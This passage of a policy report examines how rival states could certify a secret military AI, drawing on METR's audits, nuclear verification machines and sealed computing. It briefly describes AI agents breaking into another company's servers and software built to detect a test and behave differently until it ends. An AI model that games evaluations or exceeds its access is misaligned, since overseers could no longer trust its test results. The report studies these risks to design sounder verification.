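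An auditor's record helps show its independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it criticised a second report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

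B would want A's auditor to compare what A tells B with what A says internally, which only somebody with access to both versions could do. B would have more reason to believe a pass from an auditor that had publicly failed other clients.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator such as METR, where Cotra works, is not lying. But if the evaluator publishes its evidence, outsiders do not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions, and they can see which evaluators are competent. Cotra also thinks that AI companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify.

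B would need both kinds of trust, because A's evidence would stay secret. The best remedy is to leave little to the auditor's judgment. METR had to decide how to measure the speed of research, a question nobody has settled. A's auditor could instead count the wrong labels in 2,995 agreed trials. B would know the procedure and the pass mark beforehand, and would mainly have to trust that the auditor had followed them.

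Redactions do not always matter much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and stated that, with a few marked exceptions, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR (2026) also judged five redactions in an Anthropic report that March, and thought that publishing the passages would have hurt the company without telling the public much more about the risks. Such statements from an auditor can help readers, although readers still have to believe them.

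### The dispute over OpenAI's contacts with METR

An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. METR had earlier investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

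OpenAI, however, says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers maintain in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They fear that the company's statements about them have discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to settle the matter.

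A's engineers would risk prison as well as dismissal for talking to the auditor, so A would have to give them written permission that named the auditor and listed the subjects they could discuss. A and B might also agree that A could not punish anyone for answering questions on those subjects.

### Who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments from other sources over six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

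An auditor's independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and METR works from a building that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. During the Anthropic project, a member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

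Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. Its critical reviews suggest that this pressure has not silenced it, but outsiders cannot know what it might have written with guaranteed access.

The terms for A's auditor could differ from both precedents.

| Question | Huawei centre | METR at Anthropic | Possible rule for A and B |
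| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Huawei | METR's funders, with free use of Anthropic's models | Both states, in equal shares, before the test |
| Who can stop the work? | Huawei, at the risk of losing British sales | Anthropic, by withdrawing access | Only the two states together |
| Who controls the published text? | A board led by a British official | METR, except that Anthropic can redact | Nobody after the start, because the states agree on the wording beforehand |
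| Can the auditor report obstruction? | Yes, through the board | It can disclose redactions | Yes, in fixed phrases |

Paying the auditor beforehand matters because an auditor paid only if the system passes has a reason to pass it. The promise of another contract could have the same effect, so A and B could hire the auditor for a fixed number of years and bar it from any other work for either of them during that time and for some years afterwards.

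A could still refuse the auditor access, even after signing an agreement to allow it. Midway through METR's project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, but it could tell readers that the check had been dropped. A's auditor would need the same right. Otherwise A could cancel every test that was going badly, and B would hear only about the ones that went well.

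But a detailed complaint would leak information. If the auditor announced that A had refused to hand over its trials with radio jamming, B would know where to look for a weakness. The auditor could instead choose from three agreed phrases:

1. A provided everything the auditor requested.
2. A withheld something, but it did not affect the verdict.
3. A withheld something that the auditor needed, so there is no verdict.

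A could get a few days to reconsider before the auditor sent the third phrase. There should be no other redactions, because the certificate would contain no evidence to redact.

Finally, the auditor has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. It also disclosed two attacks on its systems in 2026. In March somebody stole a digital key and used it to run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR does not believe they obtained anything sensitive. An auditor holding A's failure cases would be a target for national intelligence services, so it should probably leave every file on A's premises.

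### Two auditors, one trusted by each state

Two rival states could each choose an auditor. Together, the auditors can be quite informative even if both are biased.

Imagine that A's auditor would pass a bad system 30% of the time and fail a good one only 2% of the time. B's auditor leans the other way, so it would pass a bad system 2% of the time and fail a good one 30% of the time. If they make their errors independently, the chances are:

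| Result | If the system is bad | If the system is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pass it | 0.6% | 68.6% |
| Only A's auditor passes it | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Only B's auditor passes it | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Both fail it | 68.6% | 0.6% |

A good system is more than 100 times as likely as a bad one to pass both audits. B gets most of that benefit from its own auditor, since a good system is 35 times as likely as a bad one to pass that audit alone. A benefits more from the second auditor, because a good system would have a 30% chance of an official "fail" with only B's auditor, but has a 0.6% chance of failing both audits.

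With these numbers, B learns nothing when the two auditors disagree, because a split is equally likely for a bad system and a good one. Splits happen about 31% of the time. Real biases would not be so symmetrical, but a split along national lines would usually still be weak evidence.

The two auditors could reduce disagreements by signing a joint record of the facts before giving their opinions. If both had counted the labeling errors in the same trials, they could disagree only about particular flights, and an arbitrator might be able to settle those disputes.

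A would again have to show its system to somebody B trusts. It could reduce the risk by choosing B's auditor from a list of candidates B proposed, or by showing B's auditor less than its own. For example, A's auditor could examine the full radar recordings while B's checked only the procedure and the count. But B would then have to rely on A's auditor to confirm that the recordings were real.

### Laws that may exclude every acceptable auditor

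Even if B accepts an auditor, A's own laws may forbid the visit. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its citizens. Its arms export rules treat showing a foreigner technical data about a weapon as an export, even if the foreigner is in the United States. A Swiss engineer would need a licence or a special exemption, and the rules generally deny licences for China and Russia.

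China's laws are at least as strict. Illegally giving state secrets to foreigners can bring a life sentence in serious cases, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. Foreign firms that investigate Chinese companies have had trouble even with civilian work. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on businesses, and detained five local employees.

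People who hold a security clearance usually promise lifelong secrecy and must report their contacts with foreigners. A would see these obligations as protection, but B might think the auditor owed a duty to A. An auditor based in either country could also receive a secret order to hand over its files. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and American agencies can compel companies to provide some kinds of data and forbid them to disclose the demand.

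Governments can change these rules when they want to. For years China cited secrecy laws in refusing to let American regulators inspect the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that could force those companies off American stock exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors read complete audit papers in Hong Kong that autumn.

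The agreement is encouraging because it involved the two most likely candidates for a military certificate. But it covered company accounts, and China conceded only under the threat of a large financial loss. Shortly before the agreement, five big state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. This allowed the companies with perhaps the most sensitive records to avoid inspection. A could similarly decline to seek a certificate for its most secret systems.

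A and B would probably need a treaty authorising named auditors to see specified material and protecting them from prosecution for doing so. In the United States, that might require Congress to act. A could ask for a much smaller exemption if the auditor never saw classified data and read only an agreed, unclassified answer from a machine.

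## Measuring a secret object and reporting only pass or fail

From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on designing a machine that would measure a secret object and report only pass or fail. Their project, the Trilateral Initiative, sought to let the agency's inspectors check plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning how the weapons were made. The initiative is the closest precedent for certifying military AI, since it involved two rivals, a third party and a classified object. No inspector ever used the machine on a real weapon component, but Russian engineers eventually built one that worked.

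A machine can measure a secret object and report only whether it passes or fails. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) compares such a machine to a trusted third party. But somebody has to build the machine, and each side may fear that the other has tampered with it.

### How much to confirm

In 1993 the United States offered 12 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for IAEA inspection, but it could take the material back at any time. The Trilateral Initiative aimed to make such commitments permanent and to cover classified items, including whole warheads, which ordinary IAEA inspections could not handle.

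In *The Trilateral Initiative* (2008), Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, lists four levels of ambition that the parties considered. Each has a rough equivalent for A's air-defence system.

| Level | What inspectors would confirm | Equivalent for A's system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The state has given up plutonium in an unclassified form | A program with no secrets in it passed the test |
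| 2 | A sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium, whatever its origin | A sealed program passed the test, whatever its origin |
| 3 | The container holds a warhead, or a part of one, of a named model | The sealed program is version 4.2 |
| 4 | The warhead came off a particular weapon system | Version 4.2 is the program that A's air-defence units use |

They chose Level 2. Level 1 needed no new system, but turning weapon parts into unclassified material could have taken decades. Level 3 would have exposed more secrets and required a radiation fingerprint from a warhead the inspectors knew to be genuine. Level 4 would have added to those problems.

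This choice suited plutonium better than it would suit AI. Locking up several kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium limits what a state can build, even if the plutonium never came from a warhead. But B gains nothing from learning that some program passed a test unless that program controls A's missiles. A and B would therefore have to aim for the levels that the three parties thought too difficult.

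The three parties also had less freedom to disclose secrets than A and B would. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states build a bomb, and Shea argues that this covers disclosures to the IAEA. Russia and the United States therefore could not have shown the inspectors a warhead design even if both had wanted to. No such treaty covers military AI, so A could change its secrecy rules if the intermediary needed to see more.

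#### The "1 percent" yardstick

Inspectors could not measure every container every year, so the parties had to decide how much cheating would matter. They assumed that if a state took back about 1% of the monitored stock, it could signal a strategic change. They never formally adopted the figure, but they used it to decide how many containers to sample.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and 10 of them are fakes. Inspectors who want a 95% chance of picking at least one fake must measure 258 containers. If they only needed to catch cheating that involved 100 or more fakes, they could measure fewer than 30.

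The yardstick works for plutonium because a state has to move it one container at a time. A could send a software update to all its air-defence units overnight, so a small violation could spread to every unit before the intermediary arrived. The sampling calculation could still help find a few units with altered software, but B could not assume that cheating would start small.

### How the machine worked

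The parties first looked for a detector that could not pick up anything secret, and found none. So they decided to use ordinary, intrusive detectors and to hide the readings behind an information barrier. Inspectors would learn only whether a container had three attributes, which are agreed, unclassified properties with a threshold:

1. It contains plutonium. A detector picks up gamma rays at energies characteristic of plutonium.
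2. The plutonium is weapons-grade, with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. The same detector compares the gamma rays from the two isotopes.
3. There is more plutonium than an agreed minimum, which could differ from one storage site to another.

The third attribute needs two detectors. Plutonium-240 atoms often split on their own and release neutrons in small bursts. A neutron counter can use the bursts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray readings show what fraction of the plutonium it makes up. Ignoring the rarer isotopes,

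total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ fraction that is plutonium-240

If a container holds 231 g of plutonium-240, and this is 6.6% of the plutonium, the total is 3.5 kg. A state might regard both the percentage and the total as secret, but the inspectors would see only a green light.

The engineers called the machine the AVNG, after its neutron and gamma-ray detectors. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, set out its design. A measurement would go like this:

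1. The operators calibrate the gamma-ray detector, measure the background radiation, and check the neutron counter with a known source. They cannot skip these steps.
2. They load a sealed container and start the measurement with a simple switch. There is no keyboard.
3. Both detectors take their readings, preferably at the same time, so that secret data spend as little time as possible in the machine.
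4. A computer compares the results with the thresholds.
5. Three yes-or-no answers pass through a data barrier, which carries signals in only one direction, to a panel of red and green lights.

A machine for testing version 4.2 could borrow most of the security features.

| Feature of the AVNG | Purpose | Equivalent in an AI test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volatile memory and no hard drives | Secret readings vanish when the power goes off | Version 4.2 arrives encrypted, and its key exists only in volatile memory |
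| Software on chips that nobody can rewrite | Neither side can change the analysis | The program that counts errors is on such a chip |
| Shielded cabinets | No radio signals get in or out | The same |
| A "security watchdog" | It cuts the power if anyone breaks into the machine during a secret measurement | The same |
| Red and green lights | Inspectors see no measurements | One light for whether all 2,995 trials ran, and one for whether the system passed |

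#### How a single light can leak a number

A pass/fail light can still reveal a secret if inspectors repeat a measurement near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 kg, a weapon part contains 2.1 kg, and the machine's readings have a standard error of 0.1 kg. The light will be green about 84% of the time. An inspector who measured the part 100 times and counted the green lights could work out its mass quite accurately.

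The same thing could happen with A's software, even if the pass mark never changed. A system that mislabels 1 airliner in 10,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. If the intermediary ran 20 tests with fresh recordings and reported 15 passes, B could calculate that the error rate was probably close to 1 in 10,000. The intermediary should therefore report only one verdict for each version, however many tests it runs.

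### Getting inspectors to believe a green light

The owner of the secret object needs to know that the machine will not leak secret information. Engineers call establishing this "certification", which is a different use of the word from A's certificate. The inspectors need to know that the lights show the result correctly, and establishing that is called "authentication". MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2010) concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that red and green lights alone give inspectors little confidence, because a display that cannot reveal the secret also shows little about the measurement.

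Their main remedy was to give the machine two modes. In secure mode, inspectors see only the lights. In open mode, they measure an unclassified sample and see both the lights and all the data. If the lights match the data each time, the inspectors have some reason to trust the lights when the data are hidden.

This reasoning fails if the machine can work honestly in open mode and cheat in secure mode. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the designers used two computers to prevent this. The control computer detects what kind of container is inside and sets the mode. The measurement computer analyses the radiation. It can send signals to the control computer but cannot receive any, so it has to treat every object the same way.

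An AI test could have two modes as well. The intermediary could run an unclassified aircraft classifier in open mode, check every label, and then run version 4.2 with only the lights visible. But isolating the measurement computer would no longer be enough, because the object under test is a program. Plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it, but A could write software that recognised a test and behaved more cautiously until it was over, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. To prevent this, the recordings would have to look like live radar data, including the clock times and the usual faults.

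#### Faults that nobody could diagnose

American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. At the second demonstration, Russian visitors chose a sample for the engineers to measure again, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. The prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Langner and colleagues report that the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode hid the diagnostic information.

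They suggested letting the host read error codes on a private display. The codes would pass through another one-way barrier, so the host could not use the display to tamper with the machine.

A fault in the machine would be a political problem for A and B as well as a technical one. If the machine stopped after 1,873 trials, A might blame a loose cable and ask for another test, while B might suspect that A had stopped it because version 4.2 was failing. The two states could agree on how many restarts to allow and on a short list of error codes that both would see, such as "power failure" or "unreadable file".

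#### The shortage of trusted reference objects

Inspectors normally test a detector on an object whose contents they have checked for themselves. They could not do this with a real weapon part, because checking it would reveal its secrets. They had to use unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the real parts, and trust that the detector would work on the real parts too.

Langner and colleagues recommended more computer simulations to make up for this. They also proposed an electronic device that imitates a detector's signals, which would let inspectors test the rest of the machine without relying on the host's samples.

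This problem would be easier to solve for AI in one respect. Plutonium samples are expensive and dangerous, whereas the intermediary could reuse its decoy systems and copy them for free, and it already knows their error rates. It could use them to check whether the machine counted errors correctly, but not whether the recordings could expose the particular faults in version 4.2.

### Why the initiative ended

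By November 2001, Russia and the United States had nearly agreed on a model treaty with the IAEA. Shea blames the collapse of the effort mainly on the new Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested in the idea than their predecessors. Some political attention had already moved to a separate US-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium, which a different team of American officials negotiated. The IAEA heard about that agreement only when those talks were almost over.

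The parties declared the work a success and stopped in September 2002, after 98 joint events according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract. They left each country to negotiate its own arrangement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). Mayhew argues in *Verification Is Possible* (2021) that calling the project a feasibility study had made it easy to abandon, since neither country had promised to give up any plutonium.

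In their final report, the parties said they had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. That seems too optimistic, because they had not settled how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, Mayhew explains, the host would examine it by secret methods and might reject it without giving a reason or even returning it. If the host supplied it, the inspectors would have to look for hidden tricks inside a building that the host controlled. The parties had agreed to design, build and test the equipment together but ran out of time.

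Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that inspectors supply a single-use machine. The host would operate it, record the result in a form the host could not change later, and keep the machine. The host could then take it apart to look for spying devices before telling the inspectors the result. This could work for A, which would never have to return a computer that had held version 4.2. But A could claim to have found a spying device whenever the result was a "fail", so B should treat a missing result as no certificate.

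The host would have to search for more than a hidden radio, because even a single light can reveal something the host didn't agree to disclose. For example, B's engineers could secretly build the machine to show green only if A's system recognised aircraft at more than 250 km, while A thought B was learning about airliners.

### The demonstration in Sarov

Russian and American laboratories kept working on the AVNG after 2002. According to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), the United States paid for the device and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it. In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated it to American observers over three days.

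The observers sat in a conference room in an unclassified part of the site and never entered the room with the machine. They watched each morning's work on video in the afternoon, so they needed a way to check that the video was real. They handed over objects that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. They also made requests by telephone, including one for the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

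*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes more demanding tests of the machine itself. The laboratory had four certified plutonium samples, and the mass threshold was 2 kg. A 3.5 kg sample of weapons-grade plutonium correctly got three green lights. The lights were also correct every time the operators measured 1 kg samples and an imitation that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium.

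Grooves in the containers marked the samples as unclassified and let the machine run in open mode. On the last day the operators filled in a groove so that the machine would treat the sample as secret. They removed the external monitor, set the alarms, and measured the sample again. They later opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency stop, and switched off the power. The computers shut down as planned.

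The demonstration showed that two rivals could agree on a complete machine and get it to work, but it was not a severe test of accuracy. Only one of the six plutonium measurements was in secure mode, where the earlier prototypes had gone wrong. The operators also did not measure the fourth sample, which would have been the hardest to classify because it weighed 2 kg and had an isotope ratio of 0.10. Mayhew notes that the IAEA would still have to authenticate the machine before using it.

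B's engineers could watch a test of version 4.2 from another building in much the same way, and could choose which of several sealed programs the machine tested next. But the video would convince them less than it convinced the Americans in 2009, because it now takes only a few hours to generate a realistic video of a technician waving and holding up a baggage tag. A and B would need to broadcast the test live or let the intermediary's staff into the room.

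### Britain and Norway rehearse an inspection

The Trilateral Initiative involved the two largest nuclear powers. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country had dismantled one. VERTIC, an independent organisation, observed. Like A's intermediary, Norway would have to judge a weapon whose design it must not learn, though as a NATO member it is not neutral.

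Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the two countries swapped roles to avoid spreading real secrets. Norway played "Torland", which had ten nuclear bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". They practised in Norway in 2008 and 2009 with a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

The Torlanders took away the inspectors' phones and watches and covered sensitive objects. They gave the inspectors numbered notepads and read the notepads before returning them. Torland's staff also made every measurement in the high-security area with Torland's equipment while the inspectors watched. The inspectors did not check during the exercise whether Torland had altered this equipment.

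In a separate project to address that problem, the two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built a copy. It had a detector and a box of electronics made from standard parts, and it showed a single red or green light. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any part with a spare, then examine the part it removed. To cheat, a host would have to alter the spares as well, and the inspectors might find the alteration.

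The same method would work for the computer that tested version 4.2. A could provide several identical computers, and the intermediary could choose one for the test and take others home. But a modern AI chip has billions of transistors, so a hidden change would be much harder to find than in a simple box of electronics.

In December 2010 the countries returned to their real roles for an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norwegians were the inspectors, and the organisers told the British hosts to put security first. This exercise went less smoothly. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building's plans, described its purpose ambiguously, and would not discuss how they had built the container. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site. They could not plan a proper inspection because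 they could not tell how the host might fool the radiation detector.

The inspectors' idea for a measuring device was sound, but they could not judge its results without knowing about the building and the container around it. This is probably the most useful lesson for A and B. If A refused to explain how version 4.2 received radar data, the intermediary might not notice that A was filtering out the difficult flights before they reached the software. A would have to disclose the layout of the test, even if it disclosed nothing about the software.

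Britain and Norway later adapted their barrier to measure plutonium and tried it on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They improved the analysis and tested the barrier again in 2014. By 2015 it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they were still working out how to interpret a red or green light from an unknown object in the field.

### Comparing warheads without measuring the secret

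An information barrier collects secret data and then hides them. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never collecting the data. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement true without revealing anything else.

They had explained the idea two years earlier with marbles, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. 

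Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out what that number was. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would be only a 1 in 10 chance that Bob left it unchecked.

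For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors, which would normally record a secret image of its insides. To prevent this, the host loads each detector beforehand with the opposite of the expected image:

final count = (*N*max − *N*ref) + *N*item

*N*max is the count with nothing in the way, *N*ref is the count through a genuine warhead, and *N*item is the count through the object under inspection. Suppose *N*max is 1,200 and *N*ref is 700. The host preloads the detector with the difference, 500. An identical warhead adds 700, so the detector shows 1,200, the same as it would with no preload and no warhead. An object with a piece missing might add 800, for a total of 1,300. Random variation is about √1,200, or 35, so the inspectors would probably notice the extra 100.

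The host could try to cheat by preparing a false preload to match a fake warhead, so the inspectors decide at random which preload goes with which object. With 25 warheads and one genuine reference, a host with one fake has a 1 in 26 chance that the false preload is paired with it. Otherwise, the detectors show the difference between the fake and the real design, so a cheating host also risks revealing its secrets.

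Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with metal cubes instead of warheads. They used detectors in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to hack. An identical arrangement of cubes gave a flat result. The detectors clearly showed when the experimenters swapped the arrangement from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, with a 1.3% probability that chance alone would produce such a result. The experimenters used only one angle and one neutron energy, so they tested the principle, not a finished inspection system.

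Other physicists have since used lower-energy neutrons to compare objects, hiding the secret behind a filter of unknown thickness, as *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes. But *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that nobody has yet fully worked out the best protocol.

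The method also depends on having one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it from a deployed missile. It proves that other objects match that one. This is of limited use for A's system, since two copies of version 4.2 could be identical and equally dangerous. Comparing digital fingerprints is also a far easier way to check whether two files match. Cryptographers have developed other zero-knowledge proofs that verify the results of computations, and these proofs are closer to what B needs.

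### Where software is harder than plutonium

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 in a sealed container falls by less than 0.1% in ten years, so a green light from 2009 would still be right today if nobody had opened the container. But a program that A updated every three months would change about 40 times in ten years.

Plutonium also emits radiation on its own, and the AVNG only had to detect it. A's software produces no output until someone runs it on a recorded flight, so the verdict depends on the choice of recordings.

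Feeding in the flights creates another way for information to leak. A neutron counter works on plutonium from any country, but a machine that tests version 4.2 must send the software data in the format that A's radars produce. If B's engineers help to design the machine, they will learn something about those radars. A could supply a converter that turns ordinary flight records into the right format, but it would have to be inside the barrier, where B could not see whether it was also removing the difficult flights. The intermediary would have to examine the converter for B.

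The thresholds are another weakness. Glaser and colleagues point out that a host who knows them also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. With a 2 kg threshold, a host could remove 1.9 kg from a 4 kg weapon part and still get three green lights. Physical limits restrict what a host can do with plutonium, but A could retrain its software to suit the test as often as it liked.

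Joint design should carry over better. Luke (2010) concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design a measuring system together if they define the problem narrowly and their engineers talk often. The AVNG engineers met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls. The project still took more than eleven years, and Luke complains that many of the staff changed during that time.

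MacArthur and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard for two parties to design a machine together, and even harder for three. A and B could limit the work by separating the machine from the recordings. They could keep the same shielding, watchdog and error-counting program from one version to the next, while the intermediary chose new recorded flights for each test.

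## Running the test in a sealed computing facility

A computer could test version 4.2 the way the AVNG tested plutonium, by taking in secret data and releasing only one agreed answer. The intermediary could then certify the system without holding a readable copy of the model or seeing the result of any single trial. This would reduce the risk to A from spies on the intermediary's staff and the risk to B from a certifier that wanted to hide a failure.

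*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary ways to check commitments about AI: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In the air-defence case, oversight could mean people who examine the evidence, proof could mean mathematics that B checks on its own computer, and infrastructure could mean chips and buildings that both sides have inspected. A sealed test depends mostly on infrastructure, but it would probably also need some oversight and proof.

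### One test from start to finish

A cryptographic commitment is a digital fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. A would run version 4.2 and a random number through a one-way function to produce a short string of characters. B could not recover the model from the string, and A could not find another model that produced the same string.

In confidential computing, the chip decrypts the data and runs the agreed code inside a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

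With these two tools, a test of the claim about airliners might go like this:

1. A sends B and the intermediary a commitment to version 4.2.
2. The intermediary picks 2,995 recorded flights that A's developers have never seen, and sends both states a commitment to them.
3. Engineers from A and B read the scoring code. It runs the model on each flight, counts the airliners labelled hostile and compares the count with the agreed limit. Each side compiles the code and records the fingerprint of the result.
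4. The computer loads the code, and its chip signs a statement of exactly what it has loaded, using a secret key built into the hardware. Engineers call this remote attestation. A and the intermediary compare the statement with the fingerprint from the third step, and only then send the keys that unlock the model and the flights.
5. The code confirms that both files match their commitments, runs every trial and releases a signed "pass" or "fail".
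6. The operators wipe the computer's memory.

A has to commit to its model first to protect B. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows the test cases in advance can build a model that passes the audit and fails afterwards. They recommend that the developer commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh cases. The intermediary's own commitment protects A by preventing the intermediary from swapping in harder flights later.

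Keeping the flights secret after the test, so that A learns only the verdict, would also let the intermediary reuse some of them for version 4.3.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases an auditor needs. With 10,000, an auditor can distinguish two models whose error rates differ by four percentage points, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of either passing the bad one or failing the good one. With 40,000, it can detect a difference of two points. Those margins are far too coarse for a claim about 1 in 1,000 airliners, so A and B would do better to keep the rule that allows no errors. Under that rule, requiring 6,905 clean trials would cut the chance of a false pass from 5% to 0.1%, but a system ten times better than the claim would then fail about half the time.

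The code should run every trial even after an error. If it stopped at the first one, B could learn something about the error rate from how long the test took. The signed verdict also needs a fixed format, because a cheater could otherwise hide secrets in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp.

Wiping the memory is harder to verify than it sounds. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need. One approach is to make the computer fill its entire memory with fresh random data and prove that it holds that data, which leaves no room for the old contents. A could also keep and destroy the computer, which would be cheap compared with replacing an air-defence system.

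The sealed computer would take over some of the intermediary's work but not all of it.

| Task | In an ordinary laboratory | With a sealed computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the model | The intermediary's engineers have a copy | The computer has a copy that they cannot read |
| Count the errors | The engineers | Code that A and B have approved |
| Choose realistic flights | The engineers | The engineers |
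| Check that the converter for A's radar format does not remove difficult flights | The engineers | Still a person, or another program that A and B both trust |
| Guard the equipment | The intermediary | The intermediary, while A and B watch |

### What confidential computing can protect today

The basic technology, confidential computing, is already on sale in leading AI chips such as NVIDIA's H100, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that researchers have used confidential computing to prototype tests that hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Lawfare describes one demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. These partners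 wanted the test to work, whereas A and B would each have a motive to break the protection.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also says that confidential computing can support some verification now, but that it is unlikely to keep data confidential against everything a state could try.

The main weakness is physical access to the hardware, which Harack and colleagues warn might let a state extract secret data or change how the system behaves. They advise assuming that a great power with unrestricted access could defeat any protection built into the hardware. This rules out the two cheapest arrangements, which are to leave the computer unguarded in A's building, where A might fake a passing result, or in B's, where B might steal the model.

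Guards and cameras can help with that, but they cannot show whether the chip had already been compromised when it left the factory. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check every part of an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. If A were China and the computer used American chips, A might suspect that Washington had secret access to them, as it did to Crypto AG's cipher machines.

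*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that rivals can agree to physical inspections but will probably never agree on a chip they both trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, proposes a design that does not need such a chip. Powerful chips that nobody has to trust would do the heavy computing. Each side would rely on its own much simpler devices to fingerprint data, compare results and control what gets out. The checking would happen in an air-gapped room (one with no network connection).

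A and B could do something similar by putting two computers in the same room, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips. Both would run version 4.2 on the same flights, and B would accept a pass only if both reported one. As with two laboratories, this would make a false pass less likely but a leak more likely, because a spy could steal the model by getting into either computer. The chips might also round numbers differently, so A and B would need a rule for flights whose results fell just above the threshold on one computer and just below it on the other.

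### A data centre on neutral ground

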